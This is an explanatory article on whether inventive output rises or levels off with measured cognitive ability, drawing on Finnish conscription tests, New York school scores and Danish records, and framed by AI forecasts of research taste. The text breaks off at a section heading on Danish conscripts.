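# Cognitive ability and inventive output: what data on individuals show

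## What is measured, and what rising or diminishing returns mean

Cognitive ability, as reasoning tests measure it, is how well a person completes a pattern, solves an arithmetic problem, follows an argument in a text or rotates a shape mentally. People who score higher on these tests more often file patents, publish research and win scientific prizes. Psychologists and economists have studied this link by matching test scores to later careers. They disagree less about whether it exists than about whether the gain in output from each further step of ability grows or shrinks between good researchers and the best. According to the long-standing threshold hypothesis, ability above some level, usually put at an IQ of about 120, adds nothing further to creative achievement.

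People who forecast AI progress now need an answer too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projects how AI systems might come to automate AI research, and much depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong forum post, explains that a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power. The forecasters measure AI progress against the differences between human researchers. Their "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds a company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimate of the ratio between top and median research taste from 3.7 to 4.

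The superintelligent researcher's advantage depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If each further stretch of that length multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by four again, the superintelligent researcher gets 64 times as much from an experiment as the median human. If each stretch only adds as much as the first, the advantage is 10 times, and if returns vanish above the best human, it stays at 4 times. Data on people cannot settle what happens above the best human, but they may show whether returns are rising or diminishing as ability approaches that level. The question is fairly pressing because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI system that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their methods include an extrapolation of research taste.

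### From answers to IQ points

A test yields a count of correct answers, which means little by itself. Koerselman (2011), in *Bias from the use of mean-based methods on test scores*, describes measurement as devising a test that produces raw scores and then choosing a function that turns them into reported scores. For IQ, testers use a conventional function. They give the questions to a large sample of the population, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) measures spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the mean. An IQ of 130 is therefore two SDs above the population mean, or at about the 98th percentile. Because IQ gives a person's rank rather than an amount of reasoning, a person with an IQ of 150 does not have 50% more of anything than a person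 with an IQ of 100.

Some researchers don't rank the scores. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues matched Finnish conscripts' test results to patent records. They shifted and stretched the raw scores so that each year's intake had a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. This removes the Flynn effect, the drift of raw scores from one generation to the next, but keeps any bunching in the raw scores.

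Scores far from the mean are extrapolations, because the samples used to set a test's norms include very few people at the extremes. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one in 30,000 above 160. A sample of 2,000, a respectable size for setting norms, will include about three people above 145 and most likely nobody above 160.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children's marks in seemingly unrelated school subjects rise and fall together, which he attributed to a general factor that enters into every mental test. *Intellectual Precocity*, by Lubinski and Benbow, describes the structure that psychologists now mostly accept, in which three specific abilities (mathematical, verbal and spatial) surround a core of general ability. Lubinski and Benbow direct the Study of Mathematically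 Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed American children with very high early test scores since 1971. In one SMPY group, members who held patents by the age of 48 had been stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning as adolescents, while the reverse was true of those who had published in the humanities or social sciences. An overall IQ score, or a test of only one ability, may therefore miss some of what tests can predict about future inventors. Aghion and colleagues relied mainly on the visuospatial part of the Finnish test.

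### Error and ceilings

A person's test score varies from one occasion to another because people have good and bad days, and they guess. In the simplest model, an observed score is x = t + ε, where t is the score the person would average over many similar tests and ε is the error on this occasion. Reliability is the share of the variation in x that comes from t. With a reliability of 0.9, the best guess for someone who scored 145 is a true score of 140.5, because more people with very high scores were lucky than unlucky. If the error is the same size at every level, it shrinks the apparent gain in output per IQ point by a tenth everywhere, so a straight line relating output to IQ becomes shallower but stays straight. The line bends if the error is larger at the top, as it usually is on ordinary tests, because few of the questions are hard enough to distinguish between very able people.

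A test's ceiling is the level at which people start answering everything correctly. Consider a 40-question test on which a person with a true IQ of 130 has a 95% chance of getting each question right, and a person with a true IQ of 145 has a 99% chance. On a normal curve there are roughly 12 people near 130 for every one near 145, so a group of 1,200 people at 130 would correspond to 100 at 145. About 154 of the 1,200 would get a perfect score, as would about 67 of the 100, so most perfect scorers would have the lower IQ. If 30 in every 1,000 people at 130 held patents, and 40 in every 1,000 at 145, the rate would be about 33 per 1,000 among perfect scorers and about 30 among people who got 38 right. A graph of patent rates by test score would then show a difference of about three per 1,000 between these scores, although the real difference between the IQ groups is ten, and a reader could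 wrongly conclude that ability has stopped mattering.

A low ceiling can also mislead in the other direction. If a test separates people perfectly up to 130 and gives everyone above that the same top mark, the top group will include people far above 130, so average output will jump at the top mark. Within that group, scores do not predict who will produce more.

To avoid a ceiling on scores, SMPY gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance test meant for 17- and 18-year-olds. Lubinski and Benbow point out that nearly all the participants would have hit the ceiling if SMPY had waited until they reached that age. They blame the threshold hypothesis on studies with defects of this sort, and say a fair test of it requires ability tests with enough room at the top, large samples, outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings of their own, and decades of waiting. Their criticism is sound, but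 discrediting the evidence for a plateau doesn't show that output keeps rising with ability. Showing that requires results from better-designed studies. A high ceiling is also not enough if everyone in the sample has a similar score, because correlations weaken within a narrow range of scores, an effect called range restriction.

### What counts as output

Researchers measure inventiveness indirectly too, most often by whether a person has ever patented. They define an inventor as someone named on at least one patent or, in Aghion and colleagues' case, on at least one application to the European Patent Office. This is easy to check in registers that cover a whole country, but it counts someone who patented one minor improvement the same as a participant in a Duke University talent search who, according to Lubinski and Benbow, held 43 patents. Mathematicians and most other theorists hardly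 appear in patent records, and neither do inventors whose firms prefer secrecy.

Counting patents restores some of the difference between people, but it treats all patents alike, and firms differ in how readily they file. The median patent in the Finnish data has two inventors and the largest team has 14, so researchers must also decide whether to credit each inventor with a whole patent or a share of one. Citations are a rough guide to a patent's importance, but they take years to build up and come faster in crowded fields. Aghion and colleagues count the citations that an inventor's most cited patent receives in its first five years. Both patents and citations have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people account for a large share of the total, so an average over a small group of very able people can depend heavily on one or two of its members.

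Publication counts include scientists who don't patent, but they have similar problems with quality and co-authorship. A doctorate is weaker evidence because it certifies training, and scientists do most of their work afterwards. It is also a yes-or-no measure, so once most people in a high-scoring group have one, the measure reaches a ceiling and can show little further increase. Prizes recognize work that other scientists judge outstanding, but there are too few winners for most statistical purposes. Committees also award a more or less fixed number each year, so the number of Nobel laureates in physics would stay about the same even if every physicist became twice as productive.

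The choice among these measures affects the shape of the curve. A study that records only whether people ever patented will miss a rise at the top if the ablest inventors differ from other able inventors in the number or quality of their inventions.

### Returns, and the scale they depend on

Returns to ability are the change in inventive output associated with one further step of measured ability. They are rising if each equal step adds more output than the last, constant if it adds the same, and diminishing if it adds less. Output still increases with ability when returns are diminishing. The threshold hypothesis predicts a plateau, the extreme case in which the next step adds nothing.

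The word "equal" is ambiguous. In a hypothetical country, the number of patent holders per 1,000 people is 10 at average IQ and rises by 10 with each additional standard deviation of IQ.

| IQ | Percentile | Patent holders per 1,000 people | Added by this SD | Added per percentile point | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 115 | 84.1 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 100% |
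| 130 | 97.7 | 30 | 10 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 145 | 99.87 | 40 | 10 | 4.7 | 33% |

The same four rows can correctly be described as showing constant, rising or diminishing returns, depending on the measure. Each additional SD of ability adds the same amount of output, so returns per SD are constant. Returns per percentile point rise steeply, because the first SD covers 34 percentile points and the last covers barely two. Returns diminish when growth in output is measured as a percentage, because the same amount is added to a larger base each time.

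Graphs in this literature often plot ability in percentiles or tenths of the population, which can mislead because these are not evenly spaced in IQ points. On a normal curve, the average IQ of the sixth tenth is about 4 points above that of the fifth, while the average of the highest tenth is about 11 points above that of the ninth. A relationship that is a straight line in IQ points will therefore curve upward at the right-hand edge of such a graph.

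The spacing of IQ points comes from the decision to make scores follow a normal curve, so IQ points are not clearly a better unit than percentiles. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, argue that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order is potentially as valid as the original. They give the example of a test of three skills that a pupil must learn in order, scored 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the skills are reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin, few people would call the steps between scores equal. Using real reading scores, they found some rescalings under which the gap between black and white American pupils did not grow between kindergarten and third grade, and others under which it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

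Education researchers have long worried about this because they often need to compare gains at different levels. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, writes that a move from 15 to 20 must represent the same gain as a move from 25 to 30, or conclusions will depend on arbitrary scaling decisions. Nielsen, in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, makes the same point with the SAT, where equal units would mean that going from 400 to 500 is as large an improvement as going from 600 to 700.

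Better statistics do not remove the problem. Many modern tests use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. The chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates people above that difficulty from people below it, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. This frees a score from dependence on one particular set of questions. But, as Koerselman explains, one can replace θ with an exponential function of θ, which stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom, adjust the formula to match, and account for the same answers.

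Koerselman thinks it reasonable to suppose that ability is either normal or lognormal (lognormal means that equal steps multiply ability instead of adding to it). When he estimated the effects of sorting pupils into separate school tracks, the choice between the two changed the estimates by far less than their own size. That is reassuring for averages over a whole population, but much less so for returns at the top, because the two curves differ most in the upper tail. Suppose that in the invented country each SD multiplies true ability by 1.5. The ten extra patent holders per SD then become 20, 13 and 9 per added unit of ability over successive SDs, so returns that are constant per SD are diminishing per unit of ability.

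Bond and Lang consider, as one remedy, tying test scores to an outcome that has natural units, such as earnings. Tying them to inventive output would be circular here, because if equal steps of ability are defined as those that add equal amounts of inventive output, returns will be constant in any data.

Some findings hold however the scores are rescaled. Whether output keeps rising above a given score depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold hypothesis can be tested fairly. Occupations can also be compared fairly on the same test. Aghion and colleagues report that the effect of IQ curves upward more for inventors than for doctors or lawyers, and a different scale would change the shape of all three curves together. One can also compare the output of the highest-scoring person in a thousand with that of the median person, which requires only a ranking and a count.

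### Odds ratios, correlation and cause

Much of the evidence comes as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For example:

- Higher scorers: 20 of 100 hold a patent, so the odds are 20/80 = 0.25.
- Lower scorers: 5 of 100 hold a patent, so the odds are 5/95 = 0.053, and the odds ratio is 0.25/0.053, or about 4.8.

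The first group is four times as likely to hold a patent, so the odds ratio slightly exaggerates the difference here. It exaggerates much more when outcomes are common. If 80 in 100 people in one group have an outcome and 50 in 100 in another do, the odds ratio is 4, although the first group is only 1.6 times as likely to have it. Whether returns rise or diminish also depends on whether they are measured in odds or in probabilities. If each SD of ability doubles the odds, an outcome that starts at 1% goes to about 2%, 4% and 7.5%, in growing steps, while one that starts at 50% goes to 67%, 80% and 89%, in shrinking steps. A constant odds ratio can therefore look like rising returns for patents and diminishing returns for university degrees.

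All of these figures describe who produces more, not what would happen if someone's ability rose and everything else about them stayed the same. A forecaster who wants to know what a more capable researcher would achieve needs the second, causal quantity. High scorers tend to have better-educated parents, more schooling and perhaps more drive, and any of these might raise output by itself. Aghion and colleagues try to get closer to the causal effect by comparing brothers of similar age, who share a family and most of its advantages, and they still find a link between IQ and inventing. But brothers can differ in ambition and in luck with teachers. They also differ in education, partly because of their scores, and some of ability's effect on invention comes from helping people earn the degrees that get them hired into laboratories.

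## Finnish conscription tests matched to patent records

Most young men in Finland take the same two-hour multiple-choice reasoning test in the first weeks of military service, usually at about age 20. It has verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial sections, and in the visuospatial section they pick the missing piece of a pattern. Finland's registers also record what these men did later in life. Aghion and colleagues obtained the scores of men who served from 1982 onwards. A civil servant at the national statistics office then linked inventors to the registers by name, address and employer, and found a match for about 90% of the patents.

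The sample has 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 (1.35%) had become inventors by the time the records ended. The paper also gives averages of 0.9% and 1.13%, which do not fit these counts. Over three-quarters of each year's men enter service and take the test. Men whom the army dismissed for health reasons, and the few who chose unarmed service, are largely missing. The youngest men were only about 28 when the records ended, so some future inventors count as non-inventors. High scorers tend to spend longer at university and may start patenting later, in which case the data slightly understate their lead.

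Aghion and colleagues use only the visuospatial section in their main analysis because they want a score that home and school influence as little as possible. They cite earlier research on a Finnish school reform that raised verbal scores but did not affect visuospatial ones.

### From test score to the chance of inventing

The main tool is a linear probability regression, which in outline is

D = α + θ₁IQ₁ + θ₂IQ₂ + … + controls + ε

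D is 1 if a man is an inventor and 0 if not. Each IQ term is 1 if his score falls in a particular band and 0 if not, and ε covers everything the regression leaves out. The bands are tenths of the score distribution, with the highest tenth split into halves. The coefficient θ for a band is the difference in the probability of inventing between men in that band and men of similar background in a comparison band. The controls for background are age, region, mother tongue, and the parents' decade of birth, income, occupation and education. Because each band has its own coefficient, the estimated relationship between IQ and inventing is not forced into a straight line or any other shape.

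Men in the 91st to 95th percentiles are 2.4 percentage points more likely to invent than men in the 41st to 50th, and men in the top 5% are 3.5 points more likely. Having a father with a doctorate adds 2.8 points, and having a father in the top 5% of earners adds 0.7. Aghion and colleagues name the fourth tenth as the comparison band, but their full table has a coefficient for the fourth tenth and none for the fifth (percentiles 41 to 50), so the comparison must be with the fifth.

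| Percentiles | Average score (SDs from the conscripts' mean) | Inventors per 1,000 men | Difference from the fifth tenth after controls (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | −1.75 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 21–30 | −0.68 | 4 | −0.3 |
| 41–50 | −0.13 | 8 | 0 |
| 61–70 | 0.39 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 81–90 | 1.04 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 91–95 | 1.45 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 96–100 | 2.06 | 49 | 3.5 |

The average scores in the table are calculated assuming a normal distribution, and the rates per 1,000 are calculated from the published shares of inventors and non-inventors in each band. Before controls, men in the top 5% are about six times as likely to invent as men in the fifth decile, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. The controls reduce the gap to 3.5 points, so measured differences in background account for only about a seventh of it.

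### The shape on three scales

As with the hypothetical country in the previous section, the shape of the Finnish curve depends on the scale. On a percentile scale, it gets much steeper near the top. Between the fifth decile and the 91–95 band, the chance of inventing rises by 2.4 percentage points over 47.5 percentiles, or 0.05 points per percentile. From that band to the top 5%, it rises by another 1.15 points over five percentiles, or 0.23 points per percentile, 4.6 times as much.

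Most of this steepening disappears when ability is measured in SDs, because percentiles near the top cover much wider ranges of ability. The gain is then about 1.5 points per SD up to the 91–95 band and 1.9 points per SD above it. The 1.5 would be 1.3 if the calculation started from the fourth tenth. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in the 0.4-point difference between 1.5 and 1.9. A constant gain per SD therefore fits the top of the curve about as well as a rising one.

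The proportional gain from higher ability is smaller at the top. Adding the coefficients to the fifth decile's rate of 0.8% gives 3.2% for the 91st–95th percentiles and 4.3% for the top 5%. Each standard deviation of ability multiplies the chance of inventing by about 2.4 between the fifth decile and the 91st–95th percentiles, and by about 1.7 from there to the top 5%.

The gain per SD is close to zero among the lowest scorers and about 0.6 or 0.7 points around the middle. From the seventh decile up, it is between 1.4 and 2.2 points, with no clear trend. Plotted against IQ, the curve therefore bends mostly in its lower half and is nearly straight over the range that contains three-quarters of the inventors.

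These results count against the threshold hypothesis, at least for patenting. An IQ of 120 is at about the 91st percentile on a normal curve, so nearly everyone in the two highest bands is above the supposed threshold. Yet 49 in 1,000 men in the higher band invent, compared with 36 in 1,000 in the lower. Rescaling the test cannot remove this difference. With a reliability of 0.9, errors in the scores would produce a rise of only about two per 1,000 even if the true rate were flat above the threshold.

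The rise may also continue within the top 5%. In *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft with about 696,000 men, the top 1% were 3.9 points above the fifth decile, and the men just below them were 2.0 points above it. The effects are smaller than in the later paper, so the levels are not comparable, but the draft's curve does not flatten up to an average IQ of about 140.

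### A large share of a small total

Aghion and colleagues attribute 66% of the explained variation in who becomes an inventor to IQ, but all the variables in their regression together explain only 1.7% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.017). To calculate IQ's share, they measure how much of the remaining variation each group of variables accounts for once the others are in the regression. The figure is 0.008 for IQ and 0.012 for all the groups added together. IQ therefore accounts for less than 1% of the differences between men in whether they invent, and the 66% doesn't mean that a test at the age of 20 could pick out most future inventors.

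The total share of variation explained is small mainly because inventing is a rare, yes-or-no outcome. Even in the top 5%, 95 men in 100 never patent. The best forecast for any one of them is a chance of about 5%, but each man either patents or doesn't, so the forecast misses most of the variation even if it is exactly right about the group. Knowing only the rate in every band would account for about 1.1% of the variation, even though the rate at the top is six times the rate in the middle.

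The correlation between the test score and whether a man becomes an inventor is only about 0.10, partly because so few men do. Suppose every man has an underlying propensity to invent, which is normally distributed, and men above a high cutoff become inventors. A correlation of about 0.32 between this propensity and the test score then comes close to the real figures. It predicts that 0.9% of men in the 41st–50th percentiles of ability, 3.3% in the 91st–95th and 5.3% in the top 5% will invent, and the actual rates are 0.8%, 3.6% and 4.9%. In this model, the test accounts for about 10% of the variation in propensity, and each SD of ability adds the same amount to propensity at every level. The share of men who invent rises faster at high ability only because the cutoff is so far out in the tail, so the Finnish data can be explained without any special advantage for the very able.

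### Patent counts, citations and other professions

Aghion and colleagues repeated the regression with the number of patents, with citations, and with whether someone had a highly cited patent, to see whether the ablest inventors also produce more or better inventions. A patent counts as highly cited if it received at least five citations in its first five years, and about one inventor in ten has one. The researchers also ran the regression for men with a medical or law degree by age 35. The table converts their coefficients into gains per SD, again assuming normally distributed scores.

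| Outcome, per 100 men | Gain per SD from the fifth tenth to the 91–95 band | Gain per SD from the 91–95 band to the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Patents | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Citations to each man's most cited patent | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Inventors with a highly cited patent | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Medical graduates | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Law graduates | 0.06 | −0.33 |

Increasing returns to ability look clearer for the number of patents and for citations than for inventor status, partly because inventors in the top 5% seem to patent more often. Compared with the fifth decile, the 91st–95th percentile band has about 1.4 additional patents for every additional inventor, and the top 5% has about 1.7. But a few prolific people strongly influence these averages, and the rise in the gain per SD is only 1.4 times its standard error for patents and about 1.1 times for citations. These results are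 only a weak reason to suspect that inventor status alone misses something at the top.

Comparing inventors with doctors and lawyers is more informative, because the spacing of the scores is the same for all three and so cannot explain differences between them. Men in the top 5% of IQ are slightly more likely to become doctors than men just below them, but the probability rises no faster per SD there than lower in the distribution. They are no more likely to become lawyers than men in the middle. IQ accounts for 8% of the explained variation in who becomes a doctor and 5% in who becomes a lawyer, while parental education accounts for 40% and 53%.

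The choice of test section may still matter. Legal work depends heavily on verbal reasoning, which a pattern puzzle measures only indirectly. Law and medical schools also select by competitive examination, and an able student who wants neither career will not apply. The comparison does show that very high scorers do not enter all demanding professions at the same rate.

### Comparing brothers

To allow for family advantages that the controls miss, Aghion and colleagues studied 82,054 men from 41,605 families who had a brother no more than three years older or younger. They added family fixed effects, which compare each man only with his own brothers. This removes the effect of anything brothers share, such as the neighbourhood, their parents' schooling or the books at home. Among these men, the top 5% are more likely to invent than the fifth decile, by 3.5 percentage points without the fixed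 effects and 3.2 with them.

If shared family background explained the link, the coefficient should have fallen a lot. Even the small fall may be due entirely to errors in the test scores, which make up a larger share of the differences between brothers than of the differences between men in general. For example, if the test has a reliability of 0.9 and brothers' scores correlate at 0.4, the reliability of the difference between two brothers is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83. This lower reliability alone would reduce an estimate of 3.5 points to about 3.3.

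Comparing brothers cannot rule out causes that differ between them. Full brothers share only about half of the genetic variants on which people differ, so the one who scores higher may also have inherited more persistence or curiosity. A childhood illness could lower both a boy's test score and his later output. Parents may also invest more in the son who seems more promising, although some would count that as an effect of ability.

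The result also weakens when the brothers are closer in age. With a gap of at most one year, the advantage of the top 5% is 2.7 points. Among 4,117 men with a brother born in the same year, most of whom must be twins, the estimated advantage is −0.3 points (95% confidence interval about −3.0 to 2.5). This group probably includes only 50 or 60 inventors. Identical twins also have very similar abilities, so much of any difference between their scores is measurement error. The same-year estimate is too imprecise to overturn the main result, but it is a reason not to treat 3.2 points as a settled causal effect.

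### Education as a route from ability to invention

The 2016 draft seems at first to contradict the claim that IQ matters most, since a man's own education accounts for 81.7% of the explained variation and his IQ for only 16.8%. The gap is even wider in the 2017 paper. Adding education to the regression cuts IQ's share from 66% to 2%, with education accounting for 97%, and raises the R-squared to 0.077. It also reduces the advantage of the top 5% in IQ from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6. A master's degree in science or engineering adds 10 percentage points to the chance of inventing, and a doctorate in these fields adds 22.5.

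The two sets of figures measure different things. Ability comes before most of a man's education and helps determine it. Men in the top 5% of ability are 17 percentage points more likely than men in the fifth decile to have at least a master's degree by age 35, and 62% of inventors have one, compared with 11% of other men. A regression that controls for education compares men with the same qualifications, so it leaves out any effect ability has on invention by helping men gain those qualifications.

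Controlling for education also introduces a bias. A man with a middling score who finishes an engineering degree probably has unusual persistence or interest in the subject. Comparing him with a high scorer who has the same degree understates the effect of ability, because his persistence or interest partly makes up for his lower score. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) warn that controlling for intermediate outcomes often biases the results, so they leave out parental income when they estimate the effect of parental education.

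The 3.5 percentage point figure is the better estimate of what high ability at 20 leads to. The smaller figure is closer to what an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates would want, although the bias probably makes it too low. Aghion and colleagues also let the effect of IQ differ for men with an advanced degree in science or engineering. Among these men, those in the top 5% by IQ are about 2.9 points more likely to invent than those in the fifth decile, compared with 1.2 points among everyone else. About 11% of men with a master's degree in these fields are inventors, so 2.9 points is an increase of about a quarter for them. Ability therefore still matters among people with the same advanced training, but proportionally less than in the whole population. In the 2016 draft, they likewise found that IQ matters at every level of education, and proportionally more at the lower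 levels.

### How family background combines with ability

A high IQ score seems to raise the chance of inventing more for men from richer families. For a man in the fifth decile of IQ, having a father in the top 5% of earners instead of the lowest fifth adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of inventing. For a man in the top 5% of IQ, it adds 2.1 points. Aghion and colleagues see this as a misallocation of talent, in which some very able sons of poorer fathers never become inventors. The extra benefit seems to come through education, because it is no longer statistically significant once they allow IQ to matter more for men with advanced science degrees.

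Whether rich fathers help able sons more depends partly on how the increase is measured. On the rates given earlier, a high-earning father raises the chance of inventing from 0.8% to 1.4% for a man in the middle of the ability range, and from 4.1% to 6.2% for a man at the top. The increase is larger for the man at the top in percentage points (2.1 against 0.6) but smaller in proportion (about half against about three-quarters).

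In a 2023 follow-up, Aghion and colleagues tested whether parents' education itself causes their children to invent. They used data on 1.45 million people, including women, and the opening of new universities in Finland. Parents who grew up near a university were more likely to take a degree. If distance from a university affected the children's inventing only through the parents' education, it can be used to isolate the effect of that education. The results suggest that having at least one parent with a master's degree adds about 3 to 5 percentage points to a child's chance of inventing, which averages 0.7%.

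Test scores were available for 421,729 of the men. When Aghion and colleagues control for these scores, their most precise estimate of the effect of parental education falls from 4.6 points to 2.9, with a standard error of 1.2. Much of the effect therefore appears to come through something other than the sons' visuospatial ability at 20. Parental education does not seem to help the ablest sons more than others. A simple regression shows an extra benefit for men in the top tenth in IQ, but this disappears when the researchers use distance to isolate the effect of parental education. This weakens the case that family background matters especially for the most able, although the earlier result concerned fathers' income rather than parents' education.

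### The limits of the Finnish data

Only men were conscripted, so the test data do not include women, who are a small minority of Finnish inventors. The larger data set of Aghion and colleagues has 11.8 inventors per 1,000 men and 1.6 per 1,000 women. The relation between scores and patents could well be different for women, who face other obstacles.

The visuospatial score alone probably understates how much overall ability matters. When Aghion and colleagues include all three sections together, being in the top 5% adds 2.2 points to the chance of inventing for visuospatial reasoning, 1.9 for arithmetic and 1.5 for verbal reasoning. A man in the top 5% on all three is therefore about 5.6 points more likely to invent than a man in the fifth tenth on all three, compared with 3.5 points in the main analysis. The follow-up also mentions that the chance of inventing rises even more sharply at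 the top of the distribution for overall IQ than for the visuospatial score.

These data count only patents as output, so they leave out theorists and inventors at secretive firms. The records also don't show how much each inventor contributed to a joint patent.

The width of the highest band is the most serious obstacle to measuring returns to ability at the top. Half of the men in the top 5% have IQs between about 125 and 129, so the band's average mostly reflects men who are able but far from exceptional. On a normal curve, only about 480 men in the whole sample would have an IQ above 145. If 5% of them invented something, that would be 24 inventors, too few to establish whether the rate of invention is still rising at that level.

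## American school tests and Danish records matched to patents

The Finnish army tests men at about 20, after home and school have had many years to influence their scores. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Chetty, Bell and colleagues, 2019) matched patents to federal tax records and, for one city, to mathematics tests that children took at about age eight. High scorers invent more often there too, but whether they invent also depends on their parents' income and on whether they grew up near inventors.

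### Patent rates by third-grade mathematics score

Chetty and colleagues define an inventor as anyone named on a US patent granted between 1996 and 2014 or on an application filed between 2001 and 2012. They found about 1.2 million inventors in the tax records. American parents list their children on their tax returns, so the records also link many younger inventors to their parents' income. The researchers studied this link in people born between 1980 and 1984, who were only about 30 when the records ended. According to slides of the results from Brookings (2017), a research institute in Washington, 8.3 in 1,000 children of the richest 1% of parents had become inventors, compared with about a tenth of that rate among children whose parents earned less than the median.

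Tax records contain no test scores, so the researchers obtained them from New York City's public schools. This smaller sample has about 430,000 children, and about 450 of them, or one in 1,000, had become inventors. The Finnish rate is 13 times higher, partly because most of the Finns were older and all were men.

The Brookings slides plot the inventor rate against third-grade mathematics scores, measured in SDs. The rate rises slowly up to about the 90th percentile and quickly above it. Since the axis is in SDs, this steepening does not come from plotting percentiles. Even in the highest group, which averages about two SDs above the mean, the rate is below five per 1,000.

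The steeper rise at the top could, however, come from the rarity of inventing. The propensity model that came close to the Finnish figures, with a correlation of 0.32 between score and propensity, includes no special advantage for the very able. If only one person in 1,000 passes the cutoff for inventing, it predicts about 0.5 inventors per 1,000 in the fifth tenth of scores, 2.8 in the 91st–95th percentiles and 5.5 in the top 5%. The predicted gain per SD is about three times as large at the top as below it. The American rates at the top are slightly lower than predicted, which suggests a correlation of at most about 0.3. A test taken at age eight should show a somewhat weaker link.

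The New York data include too few inventors to show how patenting varies with test scores within the top 5%. That group is about 21,500 children, of whom fewer than five per 1,000, or at most about 110, became inventors. That is still enough to show that they patent more than average pupils.

### How much of the income gap early scores explain

Children of richer parents score higher on average, so ability might explain some of the gap in inventing between richer and poorer children. To find out how much, Chetty and colleagues compared children from the richest fifth of families with everyone else. They gave more weight to high scorers in the second group until its mix of scores matched the first group's, then recalculated its inventor rate. For example, if the inventor rate were 20 per 10,000 for the richer children and 10 for the others, and reweighting raised the second rate to 13.1, scores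 would explain 3.1 of the gap of 10, or 31%.

The real figure for third-grade mathematics is also 31%. It rises with each later grade, to about half by the eighth. Chetty and colleagues think this is because poorer children fall further behind as they go through school. Tests of older children may also better measure the abilities that inventors use, which would raise the share even if nobody fell behind. Either way, a test at 20 would probably explain still more of the gap, so the Finnish finding that scores matter more than parents' income does not contradict the American one.

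The unexplained 69% does not measure lost opportunity. Test-day error accounts for very little of it, since with a reliability of 0.9, error-free scores would explain about 34% of the gap instead of 31%. A more serious problem is that a single mathematics test at age eight is a narrow measure. It misses most spatial ability and anything that develops later, for genetic or other reasons. The researchers therefore needed other evidence to argue that environment matters.

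### Growing up among inventors

Some of that evidence comes from families who moved. Children who move to an area with many inventors when they are young are more likely to become inventors than children who move there later. If inventive areas merely attracted ambitious parents, the child's age at the move should make little difference. Parents who move early could still differ from parents who move late, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

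People tend to patent in the same technologies as the inventors they grew up around. Chetty and colleagues found that among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. The pattern also holds within families. A child whose parent patented in amplifiers is more likely to patent in amplifiers than in a closely related field such as antennas. This match is harder to explain by good schools or high general ability, which would make a child more likely to invent in many fields but would not favour amplifiers over antennas.

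Inherited interests might explain some of the match within families, but hardly the match with neighbours. Contacts probably explain part of both. For instance, an engineer's daughter may hear about a job in her mother's industry and end up on a patent that someone else would otherwise have filed. In that case, exposure partly determines who invents, and adds less to the total number of inventions than the individual data suggest.

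Girls become more likely to invent in a technology if they grow up around women who invent in it, but not if the inventors are men. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the gender gap in inventing would halve if girls met female inventors as often as boys meet male ones. Early mathematics scores explain only a few percent of that gap.

*Lost Marie Curies*, a Danish study of 1.2 million people born between 1966 and 1985, likewise found that parents matter differently for sons and daughters. According to a summary in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, parents who are role models raise a child's chance of inventing by influencing the child's education, especially at early stages. Parents also pass on inventing directly, but much more to sons than to daughters, and a daughter is at a disadvantage if she has a second-born brother.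 Having a brother may well change what her parents expect of her, though it is unlikely to change her ability.

These results are relevant to the shape of the curve because a high score leads to patents only if the child also comes to see inventing as a possible career. More than 99 in 100 of the best third-grade mathematicians in New York had not patented by about age 30. Many will have chosen to become doctors, bankers or teachers, and some will patent later, but others had the ability and never met anyone who invented things. Similarly, contestants from poorer countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad go on to do less research than equally high scorers from richer ones.

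Chetty and colleagues find that women and people from poorer families are as scarce among the inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. If people knew their own potential and the obstacles could be overcome with effort, those with the most to gain would persist, and the gap would be narrower among the best inventors. Since the gap is just as wide, the finding suggests that some very able children never consider the career at all. A curve of patents by test score may therefore understate what the most able would produce if all of them had the chance. It may also overstate the effect of ability itself, because high scorers more often come from homes and neighbourhoods that bring them into contact with inventors.

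### Danish conscripts and doctoral study

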